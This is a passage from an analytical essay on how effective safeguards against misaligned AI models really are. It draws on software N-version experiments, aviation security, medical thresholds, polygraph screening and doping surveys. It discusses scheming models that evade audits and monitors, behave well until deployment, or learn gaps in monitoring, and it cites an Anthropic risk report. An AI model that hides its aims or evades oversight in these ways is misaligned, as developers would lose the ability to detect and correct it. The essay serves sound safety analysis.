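The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it can't be negative. It is zero only if every input that arises is equally hard, so the programs fail independently only in that case. Otherwise, one program's failure suggests that the input was hard, which makes the other program more likely to fail too.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If we choose the condition at random and then toss both coins, each has a 0.5 chance of landing tails, but the chance that both do is 0.26 rather than 0.25.

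The same formula applies to our two safeguards if we replace inputs with types of misaligned model and failures with misses. The mean miss rate is 0.2, and its square is 0.04. The variance is 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.80 − 0.05)² = 0.09, so the sum is 0.13. The effect is much larger than in the coin example because the two types of model differ much more in difficulty.

A low failure rate doesn't make failures independent. Eckhardt and Lee tried a distribution in which no program failed on 99% of inputs, and only 10% of programs failed on the hardest ones. A single program would fail about twice in 10,000 runs. A vote among five programs would cut the failure rate by a factor of about 100, but if failures were independent, it would cut the rate by a factor of more than 100,000. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 programs, rather than the 5 needed if failures were independent. Eckhardt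 and Lee had no data on real programs and chose this distribution because it seemed reasonable.

They also found that adding programs can make a majority vote less reliable. If more than half of all programs would fail on some input, a vote among more programs is more likely to get that input wrong. The same could happen to a developer that uses three monitors and acts only when at least two flag a model, perhaps to reduce false alarms. With the catch rates in our example, the three monitors would catch 99% of careless models but only 10% of capable ones. The average catch rate would rise from 80% to about 82%, while the share of harm prevented would fall from 30% to 23%.

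### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In the best-known test of independence, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to write programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each of the 27 resulting programs had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran them all on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference program.

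Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. The test statistic in the paper implies that if the programs' failures had been independent, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, more than one student remembered that three points lie on a straight line if they form an angle of zero, but forgot that the same is true at 180 degrees. Some faults appeared in programs from both universities, so the cause wasn't simply that some students had the same teachers.

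A majority vote among three programs was still much more reliable on average than a single program. Single programs failed about 700 times per million tests, and majority votes failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the votes would have failed about once. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) consider this a fairly positive result that people often leave out when they cite the experiment as a reason not to use several versions. But they caution that results varied widely around the averages, and that some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

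### What the critics said

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise and not the real method. He conjectured that programmers who followed a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson answered in 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes the critics at length.

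Knight and Leveson's best evidence is a later NASA experiment with 20 programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to them, its programmers used a method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics, John Kelly, was on the team. Its results also contradicted the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson found no sign that the UCLA experiment the critics preferred had tested this hypothesis. It had counted matching faults, but programs can fail together without having the same fault. Many of the faults behind joint failures in the 1986 experiment looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. Two monitors might likewise miss the same model for different reasons.

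The critics' point about testing matters most for safeguards, because a developer also improves its audits and monitors by finding and correcting their mistakes. In 1986, Knight and Leveson suggested that faults unique to one program might be easier to find, so testing would leave the shared ones behind. The UCLA experiment offers a little support for this. Its team removed 82 faults, including one identical pair, before accepting the programs, and found 11 more afterwards, including another identical pair. The share of faults with an exact match therefore rose from about 2% to 18%, although two pairs are far too few to prove anything. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes this as a trade-off, because debugging makes each program more reliable but may leave the programs less diverse.

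A developer that improves its audit using only the failures it can find may get a similar result. Suppose it raises the catch rate for careless models from 95% to 99% while the rate for capable models stays at 20%. The average catch rate rises from 80% to 83%, but the share of harm prevented rises only from 30% to 31%.

### Layers with different weaknesses

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. The probability that both programs fail becomes the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance between an input's difficulty for one method and its difficulty for the other. Unlike a variance, this covariance can be negative,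 so the two programs might fail together less often than independence predicts.

The random checks described earlier catch 60% of either type, so on average they are worse than the monitor, which catches 80%. But 8% of misaligned models (0.2 × 0.4) would get past both the audit and the random checks, compared with 13% for the audit and the monitor. The share of harm prevented is 72%, compared with 45%. Multiplying averages gives the correct miss rate here because the random checks work equally well on every type. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about software, where two methods that are each worse on average can produce a more reliable system than two better ones if their weaknesses differ enough.

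Small differences between safeguards are unlikely to stop them from failing together. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) studied joint failures in software and concluded that minor changes in how programmers work would do little to prevent them. By analogy, two monitors that run on the same language model with different instructions may miss mostly the same cases. A restriction on what the monitored model can access, or a random check by a person, is more likely to fail in different cases, though a capable model might find ways around these too.

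Littlewood and colleagues conclude that developers have to measure how much two methods share their weaknesses, rather than assume the methods are independent. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of programs. It was positive in the data from the 1986 experiment and negative in an experiment where researchers had planted the errors, though Littlewood and colleagues consider the second case rather contrived.

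Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment could establish that failures are independent at the extremely low failure rates the most critical software needs. The miss rates in our example are much higher, and a couple of hundred test cases would be enough to tell 4% from 13%. But a fifth of those cases would have to be capable misaligned models. If all the test cases were careless models, the developer would find that the audit and the monitor together missed one model in 400.

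## How does lower effectiveness change when a safeguard is worth its cost?

In the previous section's example, an audit caught 80% of misaligned models but prevented only 30% of the harm. A developer that mistook the 80% for the audit's conditional effectiveness, e, might pay for an audit that costs more than it saves. It might also deploy a model it should have held back, which is usually a much worse mistake.

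### The break-even credence

Let p be the probability the developer assigns to the model being misaligned, given everything the developer knows. As before, h is the probability that a misaligned model would cause serious harm without the safeguard. Let L be the loss from that harm and C the cost of the safeguard, including money, delays and the useful work that false alarms interrupt.

Without the safeguard, the expected loss is

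p × h × L

The safeguard removes a share e of this loss, whether by catching the model or by deterring it. But the developer pays C even if the model turns out to be well aligned, so the expected loss with the safeguard is

p × h × L × (1 − e) + C

The safeguard is worth its cost if the second amount is smaller than the first, which is true when p × h × L × e is greater than C. Dividing both sides by h × L × e gives the break-even credence:

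p* = C ÷ (h × L × e)

If p is above p*, the safeguard prevents more expected loss than it costs.

Suppose a misaligned model would have a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, so h × L is $100 million, and the safeguard costs $1 million. These figures are invented, and only the ratio of h × L to the safeguard's cost affects the result.

| Conditional effectiveness (e) | Expected loss prevented if the model is misaligned | Break-even credence (p*) |
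|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | $80 million | 1.25% |
| 0.30 | $30 million | 3.3% |
| 0.10 | $10 million | 10% |

A developer that thinks there is a 2% chance of misalignment would buy a $1 million safeguard if it believed the safeguard's effectiveness, e, was 0.80, because it would expect to save $1.6 million. If e is really 0.30, the expected saving is only $0.6 million, which is $0.4 million less than the safeguard costs.

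If a safeguard is very cheap, e hardly affects whether it is worth using. For a safeguard that cost $10,000, the break-even credence would be 0.0125% if e were 0.80 and 0.1% if e were 0.10. Anyone who takes misalignment at all seriously would use it in either case, but they would still need to know e to decide how much to rely on it.

### Air marshals and cockpit barriers

Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, used the same formula to assess three American measures for preventing a repeat of the September 11 attacks. They assumed a successful attack would cost $50 billion.

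| Measure | Cost per year | Extra reduction in risk | Break-even rate of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second barrier in front of the cockpit door | $13.5 million | 5% | One every 200 years |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2% | One every 50 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1% | 2.4 per year |

The figure for air marshals shows that a safeguard's success rate can be much higher than the protection it adds. Stewart and Mueller assume that marshals would stop every hijacking on a flight they were aboard, but would be aboard only 10% of the flights that hijackers chose. Other layers of security would already stop about 93% of hijackings. They therefore estimate that marshals reduce the risk by only another 0.6 percentage points, which they round up to 1. If we put the 100% success rate aboard a flight into the formula instead of 1%, marshals would appear to be worth their cost if there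 were one attack every 42 years.

The attack rate and the reduction in risk also need the same baseline. The 1% is a share of all the hijackings that would succeed without any security. Stewart and Mueller define the attack probability as the chance of a successful attack without the measure in question, which could mean only the hijackings that would get past every other layer. On that reading, marshals on 10% of flights would stop 10% of those hijackings, and the break-even rate would be about one attack every four years. Similarly, a developer that adds a monitor after an audit can count all the harm a misaligned model would do, or only the harm that would remain after the audit, but it has to use the same baseline for h and e.

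### The same threshold in medicine

Doctors have a similar problem when they are unsure whether a patient is ill and the treatment carries risks. Pauker and Kassirer introduced the threshold method for this decision in 1975 and extended it to diagnostic tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, works through the case of a patient who may have a blood clot in a deep vein. An untreated clot has a 10% chance of killing the patient, and drugs that prevent clotting reduce this to 2%. But the drugs can cause fatal bleeding, so a patient without a clot who takes them has a 1% chance of dying. Treatment therefore saves 8 percentage points if there is a clot and costs 1 if there isn't. The two balance when

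p × 8% = (1 − p) × 1%

which gives a p of 1/9, or 11.1%. The doctor should treat the patient if the probability of a clot is higher than this.

The 1% applies only to patients without a clot, because the 8 points already allow for bleeding in patients who have one. A safeguard's cost is the same whether or not the model is misaligned, so its break-even formula has no 1 − p. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives a version of the clinical threshold with the same form as ours. It divides the harm from treatment by the product of the untreated disease's severity and the proportion of the disease's harm that treatment prevents. That proportion corresponds to e. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic* (2017) also allows for treatments that sometimes fail, and finds that this can raise the threshold substantially.

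Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same risk twice. Doctors diagnose a recurrent clot only when a new clot appears, so the probability of the disease is already the probability of the outcome they want to prevent. A developer would make this mistake if it used "misaligned" to mean "will cause serious harm". In our example, a 5% chance of misalignment and a 10% chance of harm given misalignment (h) make a 0.5% chance of harm. If the developer compared that 0.5% with the break-even credence of 1.25%, it would wrongly reject the safeguard. The 0.5% already includes h, so the right threshold leaves h out and is C ÷ (L × e), or 0.125%.

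They also let patients weigh the harm from treatment and the harm from disease differently. For AI, these harms may fall on different people. The developer pays for the safeguard, but most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on others. If the developer counted only a tenth of that damage, its break-even credence at an effectiveness of 0.30 would rise from 3.3% to 33%.

Even a decision-maker who counts all the damage may not want to rely on expected values alone. Stewart and Mueller note that governments can absorb large losses, so they usually rely on expected values. But no government could absorb the worst outcomes people fear from AI, which is a reason to give those outcomes extra weight and accept a lower threshold for judging a safeguard worth its cost.

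### How effective does a safeguard have to be?

A developer that has some idea of p but little idea of e can solve the formula for e instead:

required e = C ÷ (p × h × L)

With the same costs as before, a developer that puts the chance of misalignment at 5% needs a safeguard with an e of at least 0.20. At 2%, e must be at least 0.50, and at 1%, even a perfect safeguard's expected benefit would only equal its cost.

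LaTourrette and Willis (2007) made this calculation in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* for a proposed rule on the documents people need to enter the United States by land. They put the expected loss from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, and found that the rule would have to prevent 7% to 13% of it to be worth its cost. If the expected loss were half as large, the rule would have to prevent 14% to 26%. They stress that estimating how much of the loss the rule would actually prevent is a separate and harder problem.

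They calculated the reduction across thousands of possible attacks, because protecting one target may only lead terrorists to choose another. A misaligned model could likewise switch routes when one is blocked. Suppose a safeguard completely blocks a route that accounts for half of the expected harm, but the model would switch to an equally harmful route half the time. Then e is 0.25 rather than 0.50, just above the 0.20 that the developer needs when p is 5%.

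### When the developer could withhold the model

So far the developer has only been choosing whether to add a safeguard to a model that it will deploy anyway. It could also decide not to deploy the model. Let B be the benefit of deployment, and count withholding the model as zero. The options are then worth

- deploy without the safeguard: B − p × h × L
- deploy with the safeguard: B − C − p × h × L × (1 − e)
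- withhold the model: 0

Deploying with the safeguard beats withholding the model only if

p < (B − C) ÷ (h × L × (1 − e))

This gives an upper limit on p, in addition to the lower limit from the break-even formula. The next table assumes that B is $10 million.

| e | Deploy without the safeguard | Deploy with the safeguard | Withhold the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | p below 1.25% | p from 1.25% to 45% | p above 45% |
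| 0.30 | p below 3.3% | p from 3.3% to 12.9% | p above 12.9% |
| 0.10 | p below 10% | never better than both alternatives | p above 10% |

When e falls from 0.80 to 0.30, the lower limit rises by about two percentage points, but the upper limit falls by 32. Overestimating e is therefore most costly when p is fairly high. At a p of 20%, a developer that believes e is 0.80 expects to gain $5 million by deploying the model with the safeguard. If e is actually 0.30, it can expect to lose $5 million. At a p of 2%, the same overestimate costs it only $0.4 million.

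The range disappears when the lower limit reaches the upper one. Setting C ÷ (h × L × e) below (B − C) ÷ (h × L × (1 − e)) and simplifying leaves

e > C ÷ B

In the example, e has to be above 0.10. If it is lower, no value of p makes the safeguard the best choice. For any given p, the model is either safe enough to deploy without the safeguard or too dangerous to deploy even with it.

Diagnostic tests have the same two limits. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, the doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below one threshold, treats without testing if it is above another, and tests only in between. For the patient with a possible clot, Habbema considers venography, an imaging test that he assumes is always right but has a 0.2% chance of killing the patient. The test is worthwhile if the probability of a clot is between 2.5% and 80%.

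If venography detected only 30% of clots, with no false alarms, it would be worthwhile only when the probability of a clot was between about 8% and 12%. The lower limit rises because the test would save fewer patients for the same risk. The upper limit falls because a negative result would no longer rule out a clot, so above it the doctor would do better to treat the patient without testing. If the test detected less than 22.5% of clots, it would not be worth using at any probability.

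The option of withholding the model also changes how effective a safeguard has to be.

| Probability of misalignment (p) | Best choice without the safeguard | Required e |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Deploy | 1.00 |
| 2% | Deploy | 0.50 |
| 5% | Deploy | 0.20 |
| 10% | Either | 0.10 |
| 20% | Withhold | 0.55 |
| 50% | Withhold | 0.82 |

As the risk of misalignment rises towards 10%, even a weak safeguard becomes worth its cost. Above 10%, the developer would withhold the model if it had no safeguard, so a safeguard is worth its cost only if it makes the model safe enough to deploy. A developer that considers misalignment quite likely therefore needs a much better safeguard than one that considers the risk moderate.

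A developer doesn't always need a precise estimate of e. Habbema suggests varying the assumptions to see when the decision changes. If the benefit of treating a clot is between 5 and 15 times the risk of treating a patient without one, the threshold is between about 6% and 16%, and the decision is hard only for patients whose probability of a clot is in that range. Similarly, a developer that knows only that e is between 0.30 and 0.80 should deploy with the safeguard at a p of 8% and withhold the model at a p of 60%. But at any p from 12.9% to 45%, the right decision depends on e, so better evidence about e could be very valuable.

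"Withhold" here has to mean that nobody uses the model, including the developer's own staff. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to only a small set of customers, but all six routes to serious harm in its April 2026 report involve use inside the company. A limited release is a fourth option, with smaller B and h × L, and the developer should compare it with the others in the same way.

### When both p and e are uncertain

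A developer is usually unsure of both p and e, and the same facts may affect both. Suppose it thinks two situations are equally likely. In one, the model is bad at hiding things and is probably aligned, so p is 1% and e is 0.8. In the other, the model is much better at hiding things than it seems, so p is 19% and e is 0.2.

The average p is 10% and the average e is 0.5, and multiplying them gives 5%. But the expected loss that the safeguard prevents depends on the average of p × e, which is

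(1% × 0.8 + 19% × 0.2) ÷ 2 = 2.3%

If h × L is $100 million, the safeguard prevents $2.3 million of expected loss, less than half of the $5 million calculated from the separate averages. A safeguard that cost $3 million would look worth buying based on the $5 million figure, but it would cost more than the expected loss it prevents.

The error comes from averaging e over all cases instead of only those where the model is misaligned. Misalignment is 19 times as likely in the second state as in the first, so if the model is misaligned, there is a 95% chance that the developer is in the second state, where the safeguard works badly. The correct e is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23, and the correct result is 10% × 0.23 = 2.3%.

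The next table shows what each option is worth in each state, in millions of dollars, if the safeguard costs $1 million.

| | p = 1%, e = 0.8 | p = 19%, e = 0.2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy without the safeguard | 9.0 | −9.0 | 0 |
| Deploy with the safeguard | 8.8 | −6.2 | 1.3 |
| Withhold the model | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deploying with the safeguard is best on average but not in either state, because the safeguard is barely necessary in the first and far too weak in the second. If the developer knew which state it was in, it would deploy without the safeguard in the first and withhold the model in the second, for an average of $4.5 million. That information would be worth $3.2 million, more than three times the cost of the safeguard.

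A similar correlation probably exists for real models. In its April report, Anthropic separately assessed how likely Mythos Preview was to attempt serious harm and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. It used tests of the model's covert capabilities as evidence for both. If those tests understated these capabilities, the model would be more likely to have concealed misaligned aims from the audit and more likely to get past the monitors. Anthropic also used much other evidence, a lot of it independent, and gave verbal ratings rather than multiplying probabilities. But a reader who treats the two assessments as separate reasons for reassurance would be overconfident.

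The correlation can also be positive if a developer is unsure how often its training produces careless misalignment that is easy to catch. If p is 19% in the state where e is 0.8, and 1% in the state where e is 0.2, the average of p × e is 7.7%, and multiplying the separate averages understates the safeguard's value. If the developer is instead unsure whether a model can hide its aims, p and e tend to move in opposite directions.

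### When trust leads to more access

The calculations above assume that h stays the same after the developer adds the safeguard. But a developer that trusts its safeguard may let the model do more work without supervision. Suppose this multiplies h by k. The expected harm with the safeguard is then p × k × h × L × (1 − e), and it is higher than it would have been with neither the safeguard nor the extra access if

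k > 1 ÷ (1 − e)

When e is 0.80, h must grow more than fivefold before expected harm rises overall. The threshold falls to 1.43-fold when e is 0.30 and 1.11-fold when e is 0.10.

Suppose a developer believes that e is 0.80 and gives the model enough extra access to triple h. The developer expects harm to fall by 40%, because 3 × 0.2 is 0.6. If e is really 0.30, harm more than doubles, because 3 × 0.7 is 2.1.

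The extra access can still be worthwhile even if it causes more harm, since it also brings more benefit. At a p of 5%, the expected harm in this example rises from $5 million to $10.5 million. Including the safeguard's $1 million cost, the access would have to bring at least $6.5 million of extra benefit to be worthwhile. But the developer thinks the expected harm will fall to $3 million, so it would go ahead even if the access brought no extra benefit.

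People would have given the model some of the extra access anyway, because they give more work to a more capable model. Only the access that depends on trust in the safeguard belongs in k. These two causes are hard to separate for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described as significantly more capable than any of its earlier models and more autonomous in use. Whatever the reason for its access, the model had the opportunity to carry out most of the harmful actions in the report, so Anthropic couldn't rule out any of the six routes by arguing that the model lacked access.

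Wider access can also lower e. A model that works on the monitoring system might learn where the system has gaps, and human reviewers may not be able to keep up with many more tasks. If h triples and e falls from 0.80 to 0.60, expected harm rises by 20%, whereas it would fall by 40% if e stayed at 0.80.

### Does a weak safeguard mean doing less?

The break-even formula compares one safeguard with no safeguard, and a developer may have better options than either. So although a lower e raises the break-even credence, it doesn't follow that developers with weak safeguards should spend less on safety.

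Suppose p is 8% and the available safeguard has an e of 0.10. It would prevent $0.8 million of expected loss for $1 million, so it isn't worth buying. A stronger safeguard with an e of 0.80 would prevent $6.4 million for $4 million, so the developer should buy it despite the higher price. If p were 12%, the developer should withhold the model with only the weak safeguard, but could deploy it with the strong one and expect to gain $3.6 million.

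Stewart and Mueller reached a similar conclusion about aviation. They found that air marshals weren't worth their cost, and proposed cutting the marshals' budget by 75%, doubling the budget for armed pilots and installing cockpit barriers on every aircraft. This would cost $357.5 million a year and reduce the risk by 5.8 percentage points. Keeping all the marshals as well would cost another $900 million and reduce the risk by only another 0.1 points.

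A safeguard that does little against schemers may still be worth having for other reasons. The next example divides misaligned models into careless ones and schemers and uses different invented figures for each. The same safeguard covers both and costs $1 million.

| | Careless | Scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Probability (p) | 10% | 1% |
| Expected loss if the model is of this kind (h × L) | $20 million | $200 million |
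| Effectiveness (e) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Expected loss prevented | $1.6 million | $0.2 million |
| Expected loss remaining | $0.4 million | $1.8 million |

The safeguard prevents $1.8 million of expected loss in total, so it is worth its cost, but almost all of the benefit comes from careless models. Its effect on schemers alone would not justify the cost. The developer should run it, but shouldn't treat it as a reason to give more access to a model that might be scheming.

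The figures for p, h and e have to describe the same kind of misalignment. A developer worried about schemers might take the 1% and the $200 million from the right-hand column but use an e of 0.8, because the safeguard performed that well on careless test models. The developer would then conclude that the safeguard prevents $1.6 million of expected loss from schemers, which is eight times the true figure.

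Anthropic thinks its measures for blocking harmful actions slightly reduce the chance that a harmful plan would succeed. It also expects them to make a model less inclined to take harmful actions, but only if the model has no coherent harmful goals.

The break-even formula also leaves out benefits other than preventing harm from the model's misalignment. A monitor can catch mistakes by an aligned model, and an investigation of one model can improve the training of the next. Anthropic expects some investigations to do this even if they find no unambiguous evidence of misalignment. If these benefits were worth $0.7 million, a $1 million safeguard would need to prevent only $0.3 million of expected loss from misalignment, and its break-even credence at e = 0.30 would fall from 3.3% to 1%.

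## What happens in other fields when the person tested is trying to pass?

The catch rates for careless and capable models in the last two sections were invented, because no developer has measured a safeguard against a model confirmed to be scheming. Medicine, security screening and sport have real data on how well a test works on different people, including people who want to beat it. The reliability of those data depends on how researchers found out who was really ill, lying or doping.

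### A blood test that missed early cancer

In 1978, David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein warned that a medical test can look better in a study than it is in practice if the study covers too narrow a range of patients. A study might compare people who are obviously ill with people who are obviously healthy, whereas doctors need the test for people in between. Researchers call this spectrum bias. *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) defines it as a difference in a test's catch rate or false alarm rate between patients with different presentations of the same disease.

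*Carcinoembryonic Antigen in the Diagnosis and Management of Colorectal Carcinoma* (Livingstone, Hampson and colleagues, 1974) measured a protein that many bowel cancers release into the blood. All 137 patients had proven cancer, so every negative result missed a cancer.

| Stage of the cancer | Patients who tested positive before surgery |
|---|---|
| A (still within the bowel wall) | 14% |
| B (through the wall) | 54% |
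| C (in nearby lymph nodes) | 60% |
| D (in distant organs) | 79% |
| All patients | 65% |

The 65% average is correct for these patients, but it could be very different for another group. Suppose a screening programme tested people whose cancers were 40% stage A, 30% stage B, 20% stage C and 10% stage D. The same test would catch only 42% of the cancers. It would also miss most of the stage A cancers, which surgeons have the best chance of curing. As in the earlier example with capable models, the test is least reliable for the cases that are most important to catch.

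Blood tests can miss early cancers, probably because these tumours release less of the protein being measured, not because they are trying to pass. A misaligned model that did only slightly poor work might be hard to catch for a similar reason, even if it made no attempt to hide.

### Negative results that nobody checked

Livingstone and colleagues could count the misses because they already knew that every patient had cancer. But doctors often need a biopsy or another expensive or invasive test to find out whether a patient has cancer, and they are more likely to do one for patients who have tested positive. In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes showed how this distorts a test's measured accuracy, a problem known as verification bias, and how to correct it.

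Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patients have a disease. A blood test is positive for 50 of these 100 and for 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Doctors do a biopsy on all 140 patients who test positive, but on only a random tenth of the 860 who test negative. Those 86 biopsies find 5 more cases.

| | Among patients who had a biopsy | Among all patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 91% (50 of 55) | 50% (50 of 100) |
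| False alarm rate | 53% (90 of 171) | 10% (90 of 900) |

To correct the error, the doctors can assume that the disease is as common among the negatives they didn't check as among those they did. Since 5 of the 86 had it, about 50 of the 860 must have it, which gives the true catch rate of 50%. This estimate is imprecise because it relies on few cases. If the biopsies had happened to find 2 cases, the estimate would have been 71%, and with 8 cases it would have been 38%.

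*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the correction can also go wrong if doctors chose whom to check based on other information about the patient as well as the test result. If doctors never check anyone who tests negative, they will find no misses, so the test will appear to catch every case. A developer that investigates only the transcripts its monitor flags has the same problem. Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would help, but only if the reader can recognise the harm that the monitor missed.

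### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions, and an examiner uses the recordings to judge whether the person is lying. The US Department of Energy used polygraphs to screen employees with access to nuclear secrets. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence and illustrated the difficulty of such screening with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of them spies.

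The committee assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning the test would rate a randomly chosen spy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. It thought the research gave no reason to expect accuracy this high. An agency can choose how suspicious a result must be for someone to fail.

| | Set to catch most spies | Set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail, out of 10 | 8 | 2 |
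| Loyal employees who fail, out of 9,990 | 1,598 | 39 |
| Share of those who fail who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Correct verdicts, out of 10,000 | 8,400 | 9,953 |

The stricter setting classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but lets 8 of the 10 spies through. The other setting catches 8 spies, but investigators then have to look into about 200 people for each spy they find. Doctors screening for a rare disease face similar numbers, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The committee pointed out that no such test existed for spies.

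### Why laboratory results didn't carry over

The 8 out of 10 in the table is based on the assumption that spies would respond like the people in polygraph research. The National Research Council found 57 studies good enough to use. All of them concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes in a laboratory, where researchers knew who was lying because they had set up the crime. In people who weren't trained to beat it, the polygraph detected lies "well above chance, though well below perfection".

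The committee expected tests to be less accurate in screening than in laboratory studies. Someone who has just taken part in a mock theft knows exactly what they are lying about, but an employee asked about ever having revealed classified information may not know whether some old conversation counts. Little depends on the result of a laboratory test, whereas a real spy could go to prison. Examiners, examinees and circumstances also vary much less in the laboratory. Four of the laboratory studies imitated screening, one of them using the Department of Energy's own test, and were about as accurate as the others. But they too gave the liar a precise, recent incident to lie about. The only field study of real screening was flawed, and its results were consistent with the committee's expectation.

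In field studies of real investigations, by contrast, researchers don't know for certain who was lying. If a suspect fails the test, the examiner may press for a confession, which then confirms the result. A liar who passes may never face further questions, so the study never records the error. This is another case of verification bias, and the committee concluded that field studies, like laboratory studies, probably overestimate the polygraph's accuracy.

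Neither kind of study provides much evidence about spies who have prepared for the test. The committee found that some ways of beating the polygraph apparently work under some laboratory conditions, but nobody knew whether they would fool an examiner trained to look for them. The committee had no access to classified research on the question. It was therefore concerned about a risk that nobody had measured, which was greatest with "major security threats", who have the strongest incentive and the most resources to prepare. If the two spies who pass are the ones a foreign intelligence service has trained, catching the other eight may prevent only a small part of the damage.

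The National Research Council thought polygraphs could deter some people from spying and prompt others to confess, mainly because people believe they work. But the same belief can lead an agency to relax its other precautions, which is the problem of misplaced trust that the previous section described for AI safeguards. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening their employees. *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2007) reports that the department ended its general polygraph screening in October 2006.

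### Doping at two athletics events

Of the three cases, only sport has an estimate of how many people got past the test. In 2011, researchers surveyed 2,167 athletes at the athletics World Championships in Daegu, South Korea, and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha. In *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, Ulrich, Pope and colleagues (2018) estimated that 43.6% of the athletes at Daegu and 57.1% at Doha had doped in the previous year. According to the University of Tübingen's *Doping study* (2017), only 0.5% of the biological tests at Daegu and 3.6% at Doha were positive. The IAAF, which governed athletics at the time, reported two positives from 468 urine samples at Daegu, both for the same stimulant.

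The survey did not reveal whether any particular athlete had doped, because only the athlete knew which of two questions they were answering. Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, they answered a harmless question: whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, they answered whether they had knowingly broken anti-doping rules by using a banned substance or method in the past 12 months.

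About a third of athletes should get the birthday question, and about half of those should answer yes. If d is the share who doped, then

share answering yes = (1/3 × 1/2) + (2/3 × d)

An estimate of 43.6% therefore means that about 46% of the athletes at Daegu answered yes.

People admit more when the way they are asked protects them. Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden figures*, cite a study of German elite athletes in which 0.2% admitted doping when asked directly, while an indirect method gave an estimate of 6.8%. Official doping tests of German athletes were positive 0.81% of the time.

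### Past use and detectable use

The laboratories at Daegu may have caught more than 1% of the doping they could have found, because the survey covered a whole year and many drugs leave no trace by the time of a competition. If 95 out of 100 dopers had stopped early enough to leave no trace, a test that caught the other five would still have caught only 5% of dopers.

Whether those 95 count as misses depends on what we want to measure. The laboratory didn't miss them, because their samples contained nothing to find. But they are misses if we want to know how much doping the testing programme prevents, since an athlete who trains on a banned drug and stops in time to pass can still benefit from it. Conditional effectiveness is closer to this second measure. An audit also prevents nothing if a model passes it by behaving well until deployment, even if the audit accurately described how the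 model behaved during the test.

### Two surveys with different answers

The larger dispute is over how many athletes doped. Andrea Petróczi, who had worked on the 2018 paper, later published the results of a second survey from the same two events. Athletes read four harmless statements about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many of the five were true. Petróczi and colleagues estimated that 21.2% had doped at Daegu and 10.6% at Doha. The next table compares positive tests with each estimate, including the first survey's minimum estimate after allowing for various kinds of wrong answers.

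| Estimate of past-year doping | Daegu | Positive tests as a share of it | Doha | Positive tests as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 43.6% | 1.1% | 57.1% | 6.3% |
| First survey, cautious minimum | 30% | 1.7% | 45% | 8% |
| Second survey | 21.2% | 2.4% | 10.6% | 34% |

At Daegu, positive tests amount to a very small share of doping on any of these estimates. At Doha, the share could be 6% or 34%. (All of these shares assume that the athletes who gave samples were typical of those who took the survey.)

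Petróczi and colleagues suggest that birthdays may have inflated the first survey's results. In some countries many births go unrecorded, and officials enter January 1 as the date. An athlete who thought of someone with that birthday would always get the harmless question and answer yes. The effect could be large, but it probably can't explain the whole gap, because that would require about 22% of athletes at Daegu and 41% at Doha to have thought of such a person, by the formula above.

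Athletes may also have answered the birthday question when they were supposed to answer the doping question. If they all had, half would have said yes and the formula would have given a doping rate of 50%, even if nobody had doped. Both estimates are uncomfortably close to 50%, although neither confidence interval includes it.

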